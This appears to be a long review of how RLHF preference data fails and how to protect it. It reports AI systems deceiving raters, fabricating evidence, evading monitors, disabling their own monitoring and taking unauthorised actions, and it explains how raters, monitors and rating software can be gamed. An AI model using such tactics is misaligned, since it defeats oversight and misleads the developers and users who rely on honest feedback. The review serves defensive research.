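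*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, examined what these trained models told customers about the cheapest product. When the table did not specify whether the product had the requested feature, Llama-3-8B said it did in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it.

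This gives better evidence than the question-answering task did that reward can favour a false claim when a true one is available. However, an AI judge supplied the feedback, so only a later test with people bears directly on human raters.

### Errors that stay out of view

Careless raters are not needed for any of this. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume a rater who judges sensibly but sees only part of what happened. Write $s$ for everything that happened during a task, $G(s)$ for its true value and $O(s)$ for the part the rater sees. From that part the rater forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and rates the task at its expected value under that belief:

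$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average of $G$ under the policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

Suppose an agent has to install a program, and half of all attempts fail. A working installation is worth 10 to the user, a failure the agent reports is worth −2, and one it hides is worth −6 because the user discovers it later. Not trying is worth 0. The rater reads only the log. If the log contains neither a success message nor an error, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the expected value is −0.6.

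| Policy | True value $J$ | Value to the rater $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and reports failures | $\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(-2) = 4$ | $4$ |
| Tries, and conceals failures | $\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(-6) = 2$ | $\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(-0.6) = 4.7$ |
| Never tries | $0$ | $-0.6$ |

RLHF selects the agent that conceals its failures, although its work is worth half as much. This happens whenever the rater's suspicion $p$ that a silent log hides a failure is below one third, so that $-6p > -2$. Once training has produced this agent, every silent log hides a failure and the correct suspicion is 100%, but a rater who has not learned this remains as suspicious as before. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ would vanish if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly.

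To define what went wrong, they separate two errors. The rater overestimates a task by $E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s))$ and underestimates it by $E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$. A bar marks the average under a policy. A policy $\pi$ shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if it looks better and raters overestimate it more:

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

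The concealing agent fits this definition, with an average overestimate of 2.7, compared with 0 for the agent that reports. The definition does not require intent, despite the word "deceptive".

Overjustification is the opposite waste, in which the policy gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less:

$$\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

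If an installation always works but leaves no message, its true value to the user might be 10, but a rater who is only 70% sure that a silent log means success will value it at 7. A long log would prove the success, but the time spent reading it would reduce the value by 2, to 8. The rater therefore prefers the long log, and RLHF teaches the agent to write long logs even though they make its work less valuable.

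The theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Suppose $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and $\pi^*$ maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. Then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The reason is that for any policy

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

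The left side is larger for $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ because that policy looks better but is worse. Its overestimate must therefore be larger or its underestimate smaller, and the other condition in each definition already holds.

Developers could try to correct for this by modelling what raters see and believe. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three, once by what Lang and colleagues consider luck. Even with perfect knowledge of the rater, developers can be unable to learn some of what the rater values. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to hide an error, so developers cannot learn from any number of ratings how the user values those two cases separately. The correction also needs a good enough model of the rater. According to *Modeling Human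 Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), ordinary RLHF assumes that raters' beliefs match reality, and the correction loses its guarantee when the assumed model does not cover what raters really believe.

### Training a model to persuade

Approval depends on what the rater believes, and some training now directly rewards models for changing a listener's beliefs, for instance to prepare them for negotiation. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) turned 1,221 historical trials at London's Old Bailey into a game. The model being trained plays the prosecutor and has three turns to raise the probability of conviction stated by a juror, played by another language model. The prosecutor may use only a fixed list of evidence, so an AI judge can identify claims that have no basis in the list.

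The reward was essentially the rise in that probability. With a juror who started at 10%, the average rise before training was 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B. After 100 training steps, it was 0.86 for both. Fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six. Of the 11 misleading or coercive strategies that the researchers tracked, the three that grew most were inventing evidence, misrepresenting real evidence, and pressing the juror to change their belief. The prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror and in nearly all games after training against the sceptical juror, so scepticism alone did not prevent fabrication. The same behaviour also appeared in conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which were not part of the training.

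Across 8,800 games, logical appeals, an honest method, were also associated with larger changes of belief, but the reward did not favor honest methods over dishonest ones.

To test whether the prosecutor's fabrications were deliberate, Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each was true on the evidence. Claims from later stages were easier to recognise as false, but models from later stages recognised fewer of them, and all the models did worse when asked during the game than outside it. The researchers conclude that some fabrication is deception and some is honest error. The test cannot show whether a particular fabrication was deliberate, because a model that recognises a false claim when asked may still have written it without checking.

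Training the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at it but barely changed the number of misleading and coercive strategies they used, which suggests that failure to recognise fabrications was not the main cause of the behaviour. Listing the forbidden strategies in the prompt cut their use by only 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Honest demonstrations reduced it more, but the effects of both the prompt and the demonstrations faded as training continued. Some models noted in their written reasoning which strategies were forbidden but still used them in their arguments.

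Deducting reward for each bad strategy worked better, cutting the number of bad strategies per game by 57% and 55% after 200 steps. Coercion fell more than distortion, and the models became less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. Starting from honest demonstrations by GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 72% and 61% and recovered some of the lost persuasiveness. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, identified the strategies to penalise, and counted them in the evaluation, so some of the measured reduction may be due to bad strategies that it no longer recognised.

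### More effort on the same evidence

Extra time helps raters only when they can see the evidence they need. A rater with an hour reads the same installation log as a rater with a minute, and both prefer the agent that conceals its failures. In QuALITY, the evidence was in the passages, and groups of three to five people without a time limit used them to establish the right answers. Wen and colleagues did not vary the deadline, so their study cannot show how much three more minutes would have helped. But their task-specific reward model learned from verdicts that people had given without a deadline, which could not help because the model never received the passage, and the raters' false positive rate still rose by 24 points.

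Experts can catch errors that conflict with something they know and other raters don't, but their knowledge does not let them see a hidden step. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with an error and 17% of those without, so spotting a mistake often did not change the score they recorded. The AI had not been trained to get errors past experts, and one that had been would probably succeed more often.

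Developers also need to know how reliable their experts are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on mental health, cites a review showing that most major RLHF papers do not report how much their raters agreed.

### Critiques written by an AI

An AI critique adds evidence if it points to something the rater can check, such as a failing test or a sentence in the source. Otherwise it adds only persuasion. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a comparison that three raters got right on their own in 27 to 80 seconds. Three other raters saw the question broken into parts with an AI's answers, one of which favoured the wrong option with 80% confidence. All three chose that option, taking 57 to 347 seconds. The example comes from a list ranked by how much the assistance changed raters' answers, so it doesn't show how common this problem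 is.

The form of an AI's help affects how well people avoid its errors. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to identify the legal provision that applied to a piece of online content, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw a recommendation with an explanation. Others got "evaluative" assistance, which set out evidence for and against the options without recommending one. When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct choice were about 11 times as high with evaluative assistance (95% confidence interval 4 to 28). People did worst when the AI's error was a near miss. Training against raters would tend to leave near misses in place, since obvious errors reduce the policy's reward.

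An assistant's evidence can also be more useful than its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an AI fact-checker that was less accurate than human raters on sentences where its confidence was lower, but still gave the raters search results and verified quotations.

Critiques can make raters agree without making them right. In a small test reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A test on one paper is weak evidence, but if a shared critique is wrong, a vote among its readers will not correct the error.

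### New evidence, and a policy that adapts to it

The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs they were rating, which gave them evidence that the policy had not written. They still accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs that the policy wrote after RLHF. They tended to write a few simple tests, and training had rewarded the policy for passing simple tests. A tool protects raters only if it includes checks that the policy has not learned to target, such as unusual inputs or tests that change from one program to the next.

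Outcomes are harder to fake. In the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues (*RLHS*) had the customer decide what to buy, simulated the result, and only then collected the rating. They compared models trained with and without this step in a study of 200 people, who rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after it | True utility | Regret rate |
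|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first column would have found the models almost equal, with the harmful one slightly ahead. The simulation works because it does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so a false claim about a product cannot improve the simulated result. The simulation can still be inaccurate, and a policy might learn to recommend products that it overrates. A simulation is also harder to build for advice with slow or complicated consequences than for a purchase with one requirement.

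The most direct remedy for hidden errors is to show the evaluator the full record of what the agent did. People rarely have time to read it, so *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the job to a monitor, a second language model that reads everything. In one task, agents were meant to answer questions by searching but could also use a forbidden source that contained the answers. Training on results alone raised Qwen3-4B's use of that source from 0.9% to 99.9%. When a fixed monitor penalised apparent deception, use of the source still reached 99.7%. Violations fell at first, then rose sharply, because once one got past the monitor, training reinforced the behaviour that had evaded it. A stricter fixed monitor caused a different problem, because its false alarms also discouraged honest work.

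Li and colleagues trained the monitor along with the agent and updated it faster. The monitor has to name the deceptive behaviour, quote evidence from the record, and explain the connection. If a third model, the verifier, upholds the accusation, the monitor gets a reward and the agent a penalty. The verifier does not change during training. Use of the forbidden source fell to zero, and the share of questions answered correctly without it rose to 46.8%, from 27.6% before any training. With the same monitor left untrained, use was 97.3%. With the larger Qwen3-8B as the agent, use was 25% to 37% under fixed monitors and again zero under the trained one, even when the monitor was a much smaller model.

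The verifier is the weak point, because it stays fixed while the other two models learn. Without a simple check that the monitor's quotations appear in the record, the verifier accepted about half of the invalid accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source almost every time. Li and colleagues prove that the agent's best strategy is to be honest if the penalty is large enough and the verifier's error stays below half the score for a valid accusation. However, the proof holds only if the error stays below that limit in every possible case. They measured average error rates, which could stay below the limit even while a policy exploits the exceptions. In a role-playing task, where the agent had to admit mistakes or hidden motives, 6% to 9% of answers remained deceptive. The method also assumes a complete record that the agent cannot alter.

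## Rating software and the companies that run it

The label used in training must be the one the human rater chose, and it must refer to the answers the rater saw. Both depend on ordinary web software, which an outside company often runs.

### From stored text to a saved label

The rating system stores each of the two answers to the tenant as a string of characters. When a rater opens the task, a server inserts both strings into a web page with the prompt and the buttons, and sends the page to the rater's browser. The page uses HTML, a language in which some characters are text to display and others are instructions, for example to start a table or run a program. After the rater clicks, the browser sends back the choice with a token, a secret code that identifies the logged-in rater. The server works out which answer was on the chosen side of the screen and saves the label.

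A browser can't tell who wrote each part of a page. If the server inserts a model's answer without marking it as text, the browser carries out any instructions in it. When those instructions are program code, security engineers call the flaw cross-site scripting (XSS), and the code can do almost anything the rater could do on the site. To prevent this, engineers treat outside text as untrusted input, which the software must handle safely whatever it contains.

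A developer has reason to treat its own model's output as cautiously as text from an outsider. If a user asks for a web page, the correct answer is program code, and a model that quotes a document or website can pass on whatever a stranger put there. Training adds to the risk because it makes text that wins comparisons more common, including text that wins by disrupting the display.

An answer can interfere with the rating page without containing any program code. In HTML, one unclosed tag or comment can hide everything after it. If the first answer on the page contains one, the second may vanish, and a hurried rater will pick the only answer on the screen. The reward model then trains on the raw text of both answers, where the stray markup appears in the preferred one. It may then reward that markup, even during reinforcement learning, when there is no page or rater.

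The software has to ensure that the rater sees the same text that is used in training, that each label comes from the person whose name is on it, and that the server records the label for the answer the rater chose. Anyone who obtains a rater's token can act as that rater, and raters can share accounts even if the software has no flaws. Rating tools often shuffle which answer appears on each side of the screen so that a habit of clicking on the left favours neither answer. An error in matching sides to answers would reverse the rater's judgement.

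### Flaws in Label Studio

Label Studio is an open-source tool for labelling data. Engineers have found flaws in it that let one person's content run as code in another person's browser.

One flaw in the tool became public in February 2025. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25296* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, one of the tool's pages displayed users' HTML, including HTML inside task data, without making it safe. An attacker needed no account, but the victim had to take some action, such as opening a link. OSV's *CVE-2025-25296* (2025), from a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the severity as medium, at 6.1 out of 10, and lists versions before 1.16.0 as affected, so upgrading to 1.16.0 or later removes the flaw.

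Label Studio had a second barrier in its content security policy, the rules that a server sends with a page to tell the browser which code it may run. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25296* (2025) explains that Label Studio had set this policy to report-only mode, so the browser would report forbidden code but still run it.

The flaw published in January 2026 was more serious. In version 1.22.0 and earlier, a logged-in attacker could save code in an account setting, and the code would run when other users opened pages of the tool. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22033* (2026) warns that the code might then obtain a victim's token. MITRE's *Label Studio vulnerable to full account takeover by chaining Stored XSS* (2026) adds that weak access control allowed a complete takeover of the account. An attacker who took over a rater's account could presumably read the rater's tasks and submit labels under the rater's name.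 vuln.today's *CVE-2026-22033* (2026) lists a patch and public exploit code by 27 January, which made it urgent to update older versions.

INCIBE rates this flaw as high under the newest version of the standard scoring system, while vuln.today gives it 5.4, or medium, under the previous one. The lower score is based on an attacker being able to alter only a limited amount of data, but that may be enough to skew a reward model trained on preference data. Suppose that 10,000 pairs include 40 in which only one answer recommends a certain law firm, and that those answers won 20 times and lost 20 times. A reward model with this trait as its only input gives it a weight of $\ln(20/20) = 0$. If an intruder reverses 18 of the losses, the weight becomes $\ln(38/2) \approx 2.9$, although only 0.18% of the labels have changed. A real reward model would learn a weaker preference, as it did with the keyword,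 but the dataset would look almost untouched.

There is no known case of a policy using either flaw to alter its own ratings. A policy that only writes answers would have needed a person's help, because neither flaw was in the ordinary display of a stored answer. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, though, because a label submitted with a stolen token looks like any other.

Agents have more opportunities because they can run programs and use networks. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that weakened safety monitoring while doing routine coding tasks. Neither company reported any change to ratings, but both cases make it unwise to assume that an agent will leave nearby systems alone.

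### The Mercor breach

An intruder can also reach ratings through the company that collects them. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In spring 2026, hackers got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attack began when a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems, and through it obtained the credentials of a LiteLLM maintainer. The group then published two malicious versions of the library. Dholakia and Jaff write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the first appeared on 24 March and that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious versions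 searched any machine that installed them for passwords and access keys.

Those 40 minutes were long enough for an intruder to get into Mercor's systems. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, confirms that the intruder had access to some of them between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The extortion gang Lapsus$ later claimed responsibility for the theft. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reported that the gang claimed to have taken hundreds of gigabytes, while other reports put the claim at about four terabytes.

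The Next Web, citing Wired, reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, Anthropic made no public comment, and Google was reportedly assessing its exposure. In June, Mercor (2026) said that every frontier lab had increased its work with the company over the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with a July report. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) described the breach as having cost Mercor its business with Meta.

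It is much less clear what the hackers learned about how Mercor's clients train their models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, wrote that reports of the hackers taking clients' datasets were unconfirmed. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, wrote in April that outsiders did not know how much annotated data had leaked.

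| What the hackers may have obtained | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|
| Sensitive personal information about some experts | Confirmed by Mercor |
| Information about clients | Confirmed by Mercor, which calls the effect "very limited" |
| Source code, a user database and recorded interviews | Claimed by the hackers and in court filings |
| Clients' datasets, including rated answers | Unconfirmed reports |
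| Labelling protocols and criteria for choosing data | Reported only as possible |

Mercor attributes the limited effect on clients to many of them using their own platforms. That is plausible, and it would have kept many guidelines and ratings out of the stolen databases. But Mercor has not said whether the hackers took any guidelines. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. A screenshot that monitoring software takes during a rating task could show the instructions, the answers and the rater's choice, even if the client stores them on its own platform.

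Mercor's accounts of the breach describe stolen data and mention no altered ratings. Whether an intruder could also have altered ratings depends on whether the keys allowed writing to a database or only reading it. The access lasted about a week, and vendors deliver preference pairs in weekly batches, so a buyer in a similar case might have to recheck or discard a whole batch.

### If grading criteria reach the training data

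Stolen guidelines could enter a later model's training data if someone posts them online or trains on the stolen files. Kannegieter expects developers trying to catch up, especially in China, to seek out such data. The hackers reportedly offered it for a million dollars. Some criteria become public without hacking, as when 404 Media quoted the instruction guide for Project Lily.

A policy can already learn what raters like from its rewards, but only by producing many answers and having them scored. A policy that had read the rating criteria could start with that knowledge. Much of this knowledge would be harmless. For example, a model that follows a guideline to give accurate and clear answers is doing what the developer wants. The risk comes from instructions about how raters check answers, because these reveal which faults raters are likely to miss.

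A rating guide might tell raters to look up the first citation in each answer. If an answer has five citations and one, in a random position, is invented, the rater will catch it 20% of the time. A policy trained on the guide might learn to put its most reliable citation first, and the rate would fall towards zero. The developer could prevent this by having the software pick a citation at random after the policy has finished writing. The rater would then catch the invented citation 20% of the time even if the policy had memorised the guide.

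Gold questions are tasks with known answers, used to test raters. If the answers leak, a careless rater can pass by looking them up, so the developer has to replace the questions. Leaked grading criteria also make later evaluations that use them less reliable, because a model trained on them may score higher without doing better work.

### Display, isolation and permissions

The safest way to display an answer is as plain text. The server converts each special character into a form that the browser shows instead of treating as an instruction. However, raters would then see raw symbols where users see formatted tables and formulas, so the ratings would partly measure something no user experiences.

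A sandboxed frame, which is a section of the page that the browser separates from everything else, keeps the answer's formatting. The developer can forbid programs inside the frame, deny it access to the rater's token, and put the rating buttons outside it. Each answer needs its own frame so that stray markup in one cannot hide the other. An answer can still conceal text inside its own frame, for example in white letters on a white background. The software should therefore allow only a short list of formatting options and remove the rest from both the text the rater sees and the text used for training, so that the two match.

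If unsafe HTML gets through, an enforced content security policy still stops the browser from running any code the policy does not allow. Developers often begin in report-only mode, which reports violations without blocking them, to find out whether the rules would break their own pages. Label Studio's policy was still in that mode when a flaw was disclosed in 2025, so it did not block injected scripts. Even an enforced policy does not block an answer that is false or that looks like part of the page's instructions.

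The machines that run the policy also need no connection to the rating system. A separate program can collect finished answers and copy them across, so an agent in training has no route to the labels. This isolation fails if someone sets it up wrongly. The test environments in Anthropic's incidents were supposed to have no internet access, and the company believes none of the incidents would have happened if that had been true. A developer should therefore try to break out of its own environment before putting an agent in it.

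Some tasks need an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. For such tasks, the developer can still block the policy from reaching the rating system's addresses, but blocking known addresses is weaker protection than having no connection.

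Separate credentials limit the damage when another defence fails. The malicious versions of LiteLLM collected whatever keys they found on a machine, so the harm depended on which keys were there. A program that sends prompts to an AI service doesn't need a key to the label database. The program that saves new labels needs permission to add them, but not to change old ones, and a vendor can keep each client's guidelines under a different key. A thief with a rater's token can still submit labels as that rater. Short-lived tokens limit how long the thief can do this, and the server can keep tokens out of reach of code on the page.

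### Signatures and logs

A digital signature can reveal whether anyone has changed a label after the rater submitted it. The rating system computes the signature from the label and a secret key $k$, and anyone with the matching public key can check it:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(x),\, H(y_A),\, H(y_B),\, \ell,\, \text{rater},\, \text{time}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the label and $H$ is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code that changes if the text does. The signature has to cover the prompt $x$ and both answers as well as the label, because otherwise someone could swap the answers and leave a genuine "A is better" label unchanged. Just before training, the developer checks every signature and rejects any pair whose signature is invalid.

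A signature proves only that the holder of the key signed the data. If code in the rater's browser changes the choice before it reaches the server, the server will sign the false label. The same problem arises if an intruder controls the signing system. LiteLLM (2026) had strengthened its security after the attack in March, but in October its release system built, signed and published another malicious version. A user who checked only the signature would have found nothing wrong. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key, so there is no longer a stored key to steal, but an attacker who controls the release process might still get a malicious version signed.

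One way to catch changes before signing is to show raters the labels the server has saved for them, on a separate page or device. A rater who remembers choosing A can then object to a saved B. This works best soon after the rating, while raters are likely to remember their choices, and it adds to the cost of every label it covers.

Signatures do not reveal deleted labels, because the remaining ones are still valid. Developers can detect deletions with an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or remove old ones. Each entry $e_i$ gets a code that depends on the code before it:

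$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

If someone deletes or edits entry 500, its code and all later codes no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so the developer regularly copies the latest code to a separate system that the intruder can't reach. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring are a reason to keep that system out of the policy's reach as well.

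A log also helps with recovery. If a vendor discovers that an intruder had a rater's token for six days, the buyer can find every label from that account, remove the suspect ones, and retrain the reward model. If the policy has already trained on the old reward model, the buyer may also need to return to an earlier copy of the policy. This is possible only if the log links each label to the training runs that used it.

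Somebody still has to search the records well. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it found in August while preparing transcripts for outside investigators. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Complete records made the later discovery possible, but a developer can train and release a model in seven months.

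### Genuine ratings that are still wrong

Every defence in this group helps ensure that training uses the label the rater chose, but a corrupted rating can still pass them all. If the rater believes the invented statute and chooses answer B, the server signs and logs that choice correctly. Stronger keys wouldn't help, because nobody has altered the label, and neither would plain-text display, because the false claim is in the text itself.

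Security software can block code because code has a recognisable form and the rating page doesn't need to run it. But a persuasive false sentence has the same form as a true one, and a rater has to read it to rate the answer. A filter for such sentences would have to distinguish false claims from true ones, and a developer who had one could use it to check the answers directly.

The same limit applies to automated readers. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was a simulation and nobody was being harmed.

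## Raters who cheat, guess or let an AI answer

A valid signature shows which account submitted a label, but not whether anyone read the two answers or whether the person who clicked owns the account.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

Three contractors on OpenAI projects described the problem to Cox (2026) for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The projects can involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor said colleagues lose their jobs "all the time" for using AI. Another admitted using it and showed what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which says its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

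Other contractors are assigned to catch these raters. Under one set of internal instructions, these reviewers may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, because the detectors are unreliable, and may not use AI themselves, even for translation. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not tell the suspect what looked wrong. Typical clues are repetitive words, too many dashes and very fast work. Most of these clues come from written critiques, so when a rater only clicks "B is better", reviewers have little evidence except speed.

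A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst answer on purpose, to sabotage the training. They doubted it made much difference, given how many other people were rating.

According to Futurism, which cites internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., contractors flooded a Scale AI project for Google with gibberish, false information and GPT-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024, and often still got paid.

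### How many crowd workers use AI

Reports of dismissals don't show how common the practice is. The best measurements come from crowdsourcing platforms, where people sign up for small paid tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise AI text that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model.

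Weeks later, a larger team that included an employee of Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, set the same kind of task there. Their paper, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky and colleagues, Communications of the ACM, 2025), found that about a third of workers used a model when nobody told them not to. The team then split 720 people into nine groups to test ways of discouraging this. Estimated use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when the team asked people directly not to use AI and showed the text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking people to use "your own words" had no clear effect.

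These measures have drawbacks. People asked directly not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords in their summaries. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best signs of AI use, and only 11 of the 31 workers identified by strong evidence admitted using it. The AI-written summaries kept more keywords than the human ones but were much more alike. This matters for preference data because developers hire many raters partly to get independent judgements.

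More recent figures are lower, at least on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports on 928 participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a manager who looks only for poor work would miss them.

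All these studies measured AI use in writing tasks, and the rate among preference raters could be higher or lower. Comparing two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters are less tempted to use an AI, but letting an AI choose leaves no text to examine.

### Why a related model does more damage than guessing

Suppose that 40% of careful raters prefer the tenant's answer B, with the invented statute. The reward model then scores B 0.41 below A. The table shows how B's score relative to A's changes when some raters stop judging the answers themselves. It assumes that the AI they use comes from the same family as the policy and picks B 90% of the time.

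| What these raters do | 20% of raters do it | 40% of raters do it |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| Choose the answer they think is worse | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| Copy the AI | 0.00 | +0.41 |

Guessing shrinks the difference but cannot reverse it. Saboteurs reverse it only if they are the majority of raters. Copying the AI eliminates the difference at 20% and reverses it above that, because all the copied labels are biased in the same direction.

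The 90% is only an illustration, and an AI that recognised the statute as false would improve the labels. But if raters use a released version of the model being trained, the two models probably share many preferences and blind spots. Errors that the model being trained cannot recognise are then the most likely to get past the ratings, and each round of training makes them more common while the developer believes it has an independent human check.

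Openly offering raters AI suggestions can also make their labels less independent. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people on subjective tasks. AI suggestions made people more confident, though not faster, and strongly shifted their labels towards the AI's. Language models appeared to perform significantly better when evaluated against these labels.

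AI can still be useful to raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, found that people and AI together labelled preference pairs more consistently than either did alone, particularly where tools could verify facts. It also reported strong biases that differed from one language model to another. A developer who wants raters to have help can therefore supply the AI, choose one unrelated to the policy, and record its suggestions, none of which is possible when raters use AI secretly.

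### Finding raters who copy

Text detectors cannot work on a click. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test for labels alone. The developer has an AI label the same pairs, then checks whether raters agree with one another for reasons that the AI's label does not explain. For a choice between two answers, a rater's score among pairs that the AI labelled $k$ is

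$$\Pr(\text{agree with a colleague on the same pair} \mid k) - \Pr(\text{agree across two different pairs} \mid k)$$

and the final score averages this over the possible values of $k$.

Suppose that, on pairs where the developer's AI chose A, careful raters also choose A 70% of the time, and two of them agree on 75% of the pairs. If they judged different pairs, their labels would match by chance $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, so their score is $0.75 - 0.58 = 0.17$. A rater who copies a similar AI might answer A 95% of the time, whatever the pair contains. That rater would match a careful rater 68% of the time whether they judged the same pair or different ones, for a score of zero. Two copiers would match each other on about 90% of pairs, so plain agreement would make them look more reliable than the careful raters.

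To test the method, the researchers took a real preference dataset and replaced some raters with simulated cheats, who guessed, always gave the most common label or copied GPT-4. The method distinguished cheats from the original raters with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for plain agreement and 0.68 for a standard statistical model of rater reliability. The standard methods worked well when few raters copied an AI and got worse as more did.

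The method works best when the developer tests against the same AI the cheats use, so it makes sense to test against several popular chatbots and the policy itself. It can miss a rater who reads the answers and then blends their own opinion with the AI's. Some of the original raters also scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had harder tasks or were cheating themselves. A low score is therefore a reason to review a rater's work, but is too weak by itself to justify dismissal.

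### Gold questions and how workers recognise them

The usual defence against careless work is to mix gold questions, whose answers are already known, into the ordinary tasks and track how many each rater gets right. If a careful rater gets 95% right, someone who guesses half the time gets $0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 72.5\%$. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 17, about 98% of careful raters pass, compared with 16% of those who guess half the time and almost none of those who always guess.

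The calculation depends on gold questions having clear answers. If careful people gave the expected answer only 70% of the time, they would average 14 out of 20 and half-guessers 12, and no pass mark would separate the two groups well. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which a company cannot see how much effort a rater makes. They recommend gold pairs with near-certain answers and the same format as ordinary pairs. In their experiments on Prolific, such pairs were a better guide to how people worked than traditional attention checks, which tell the reader to give a particular response.

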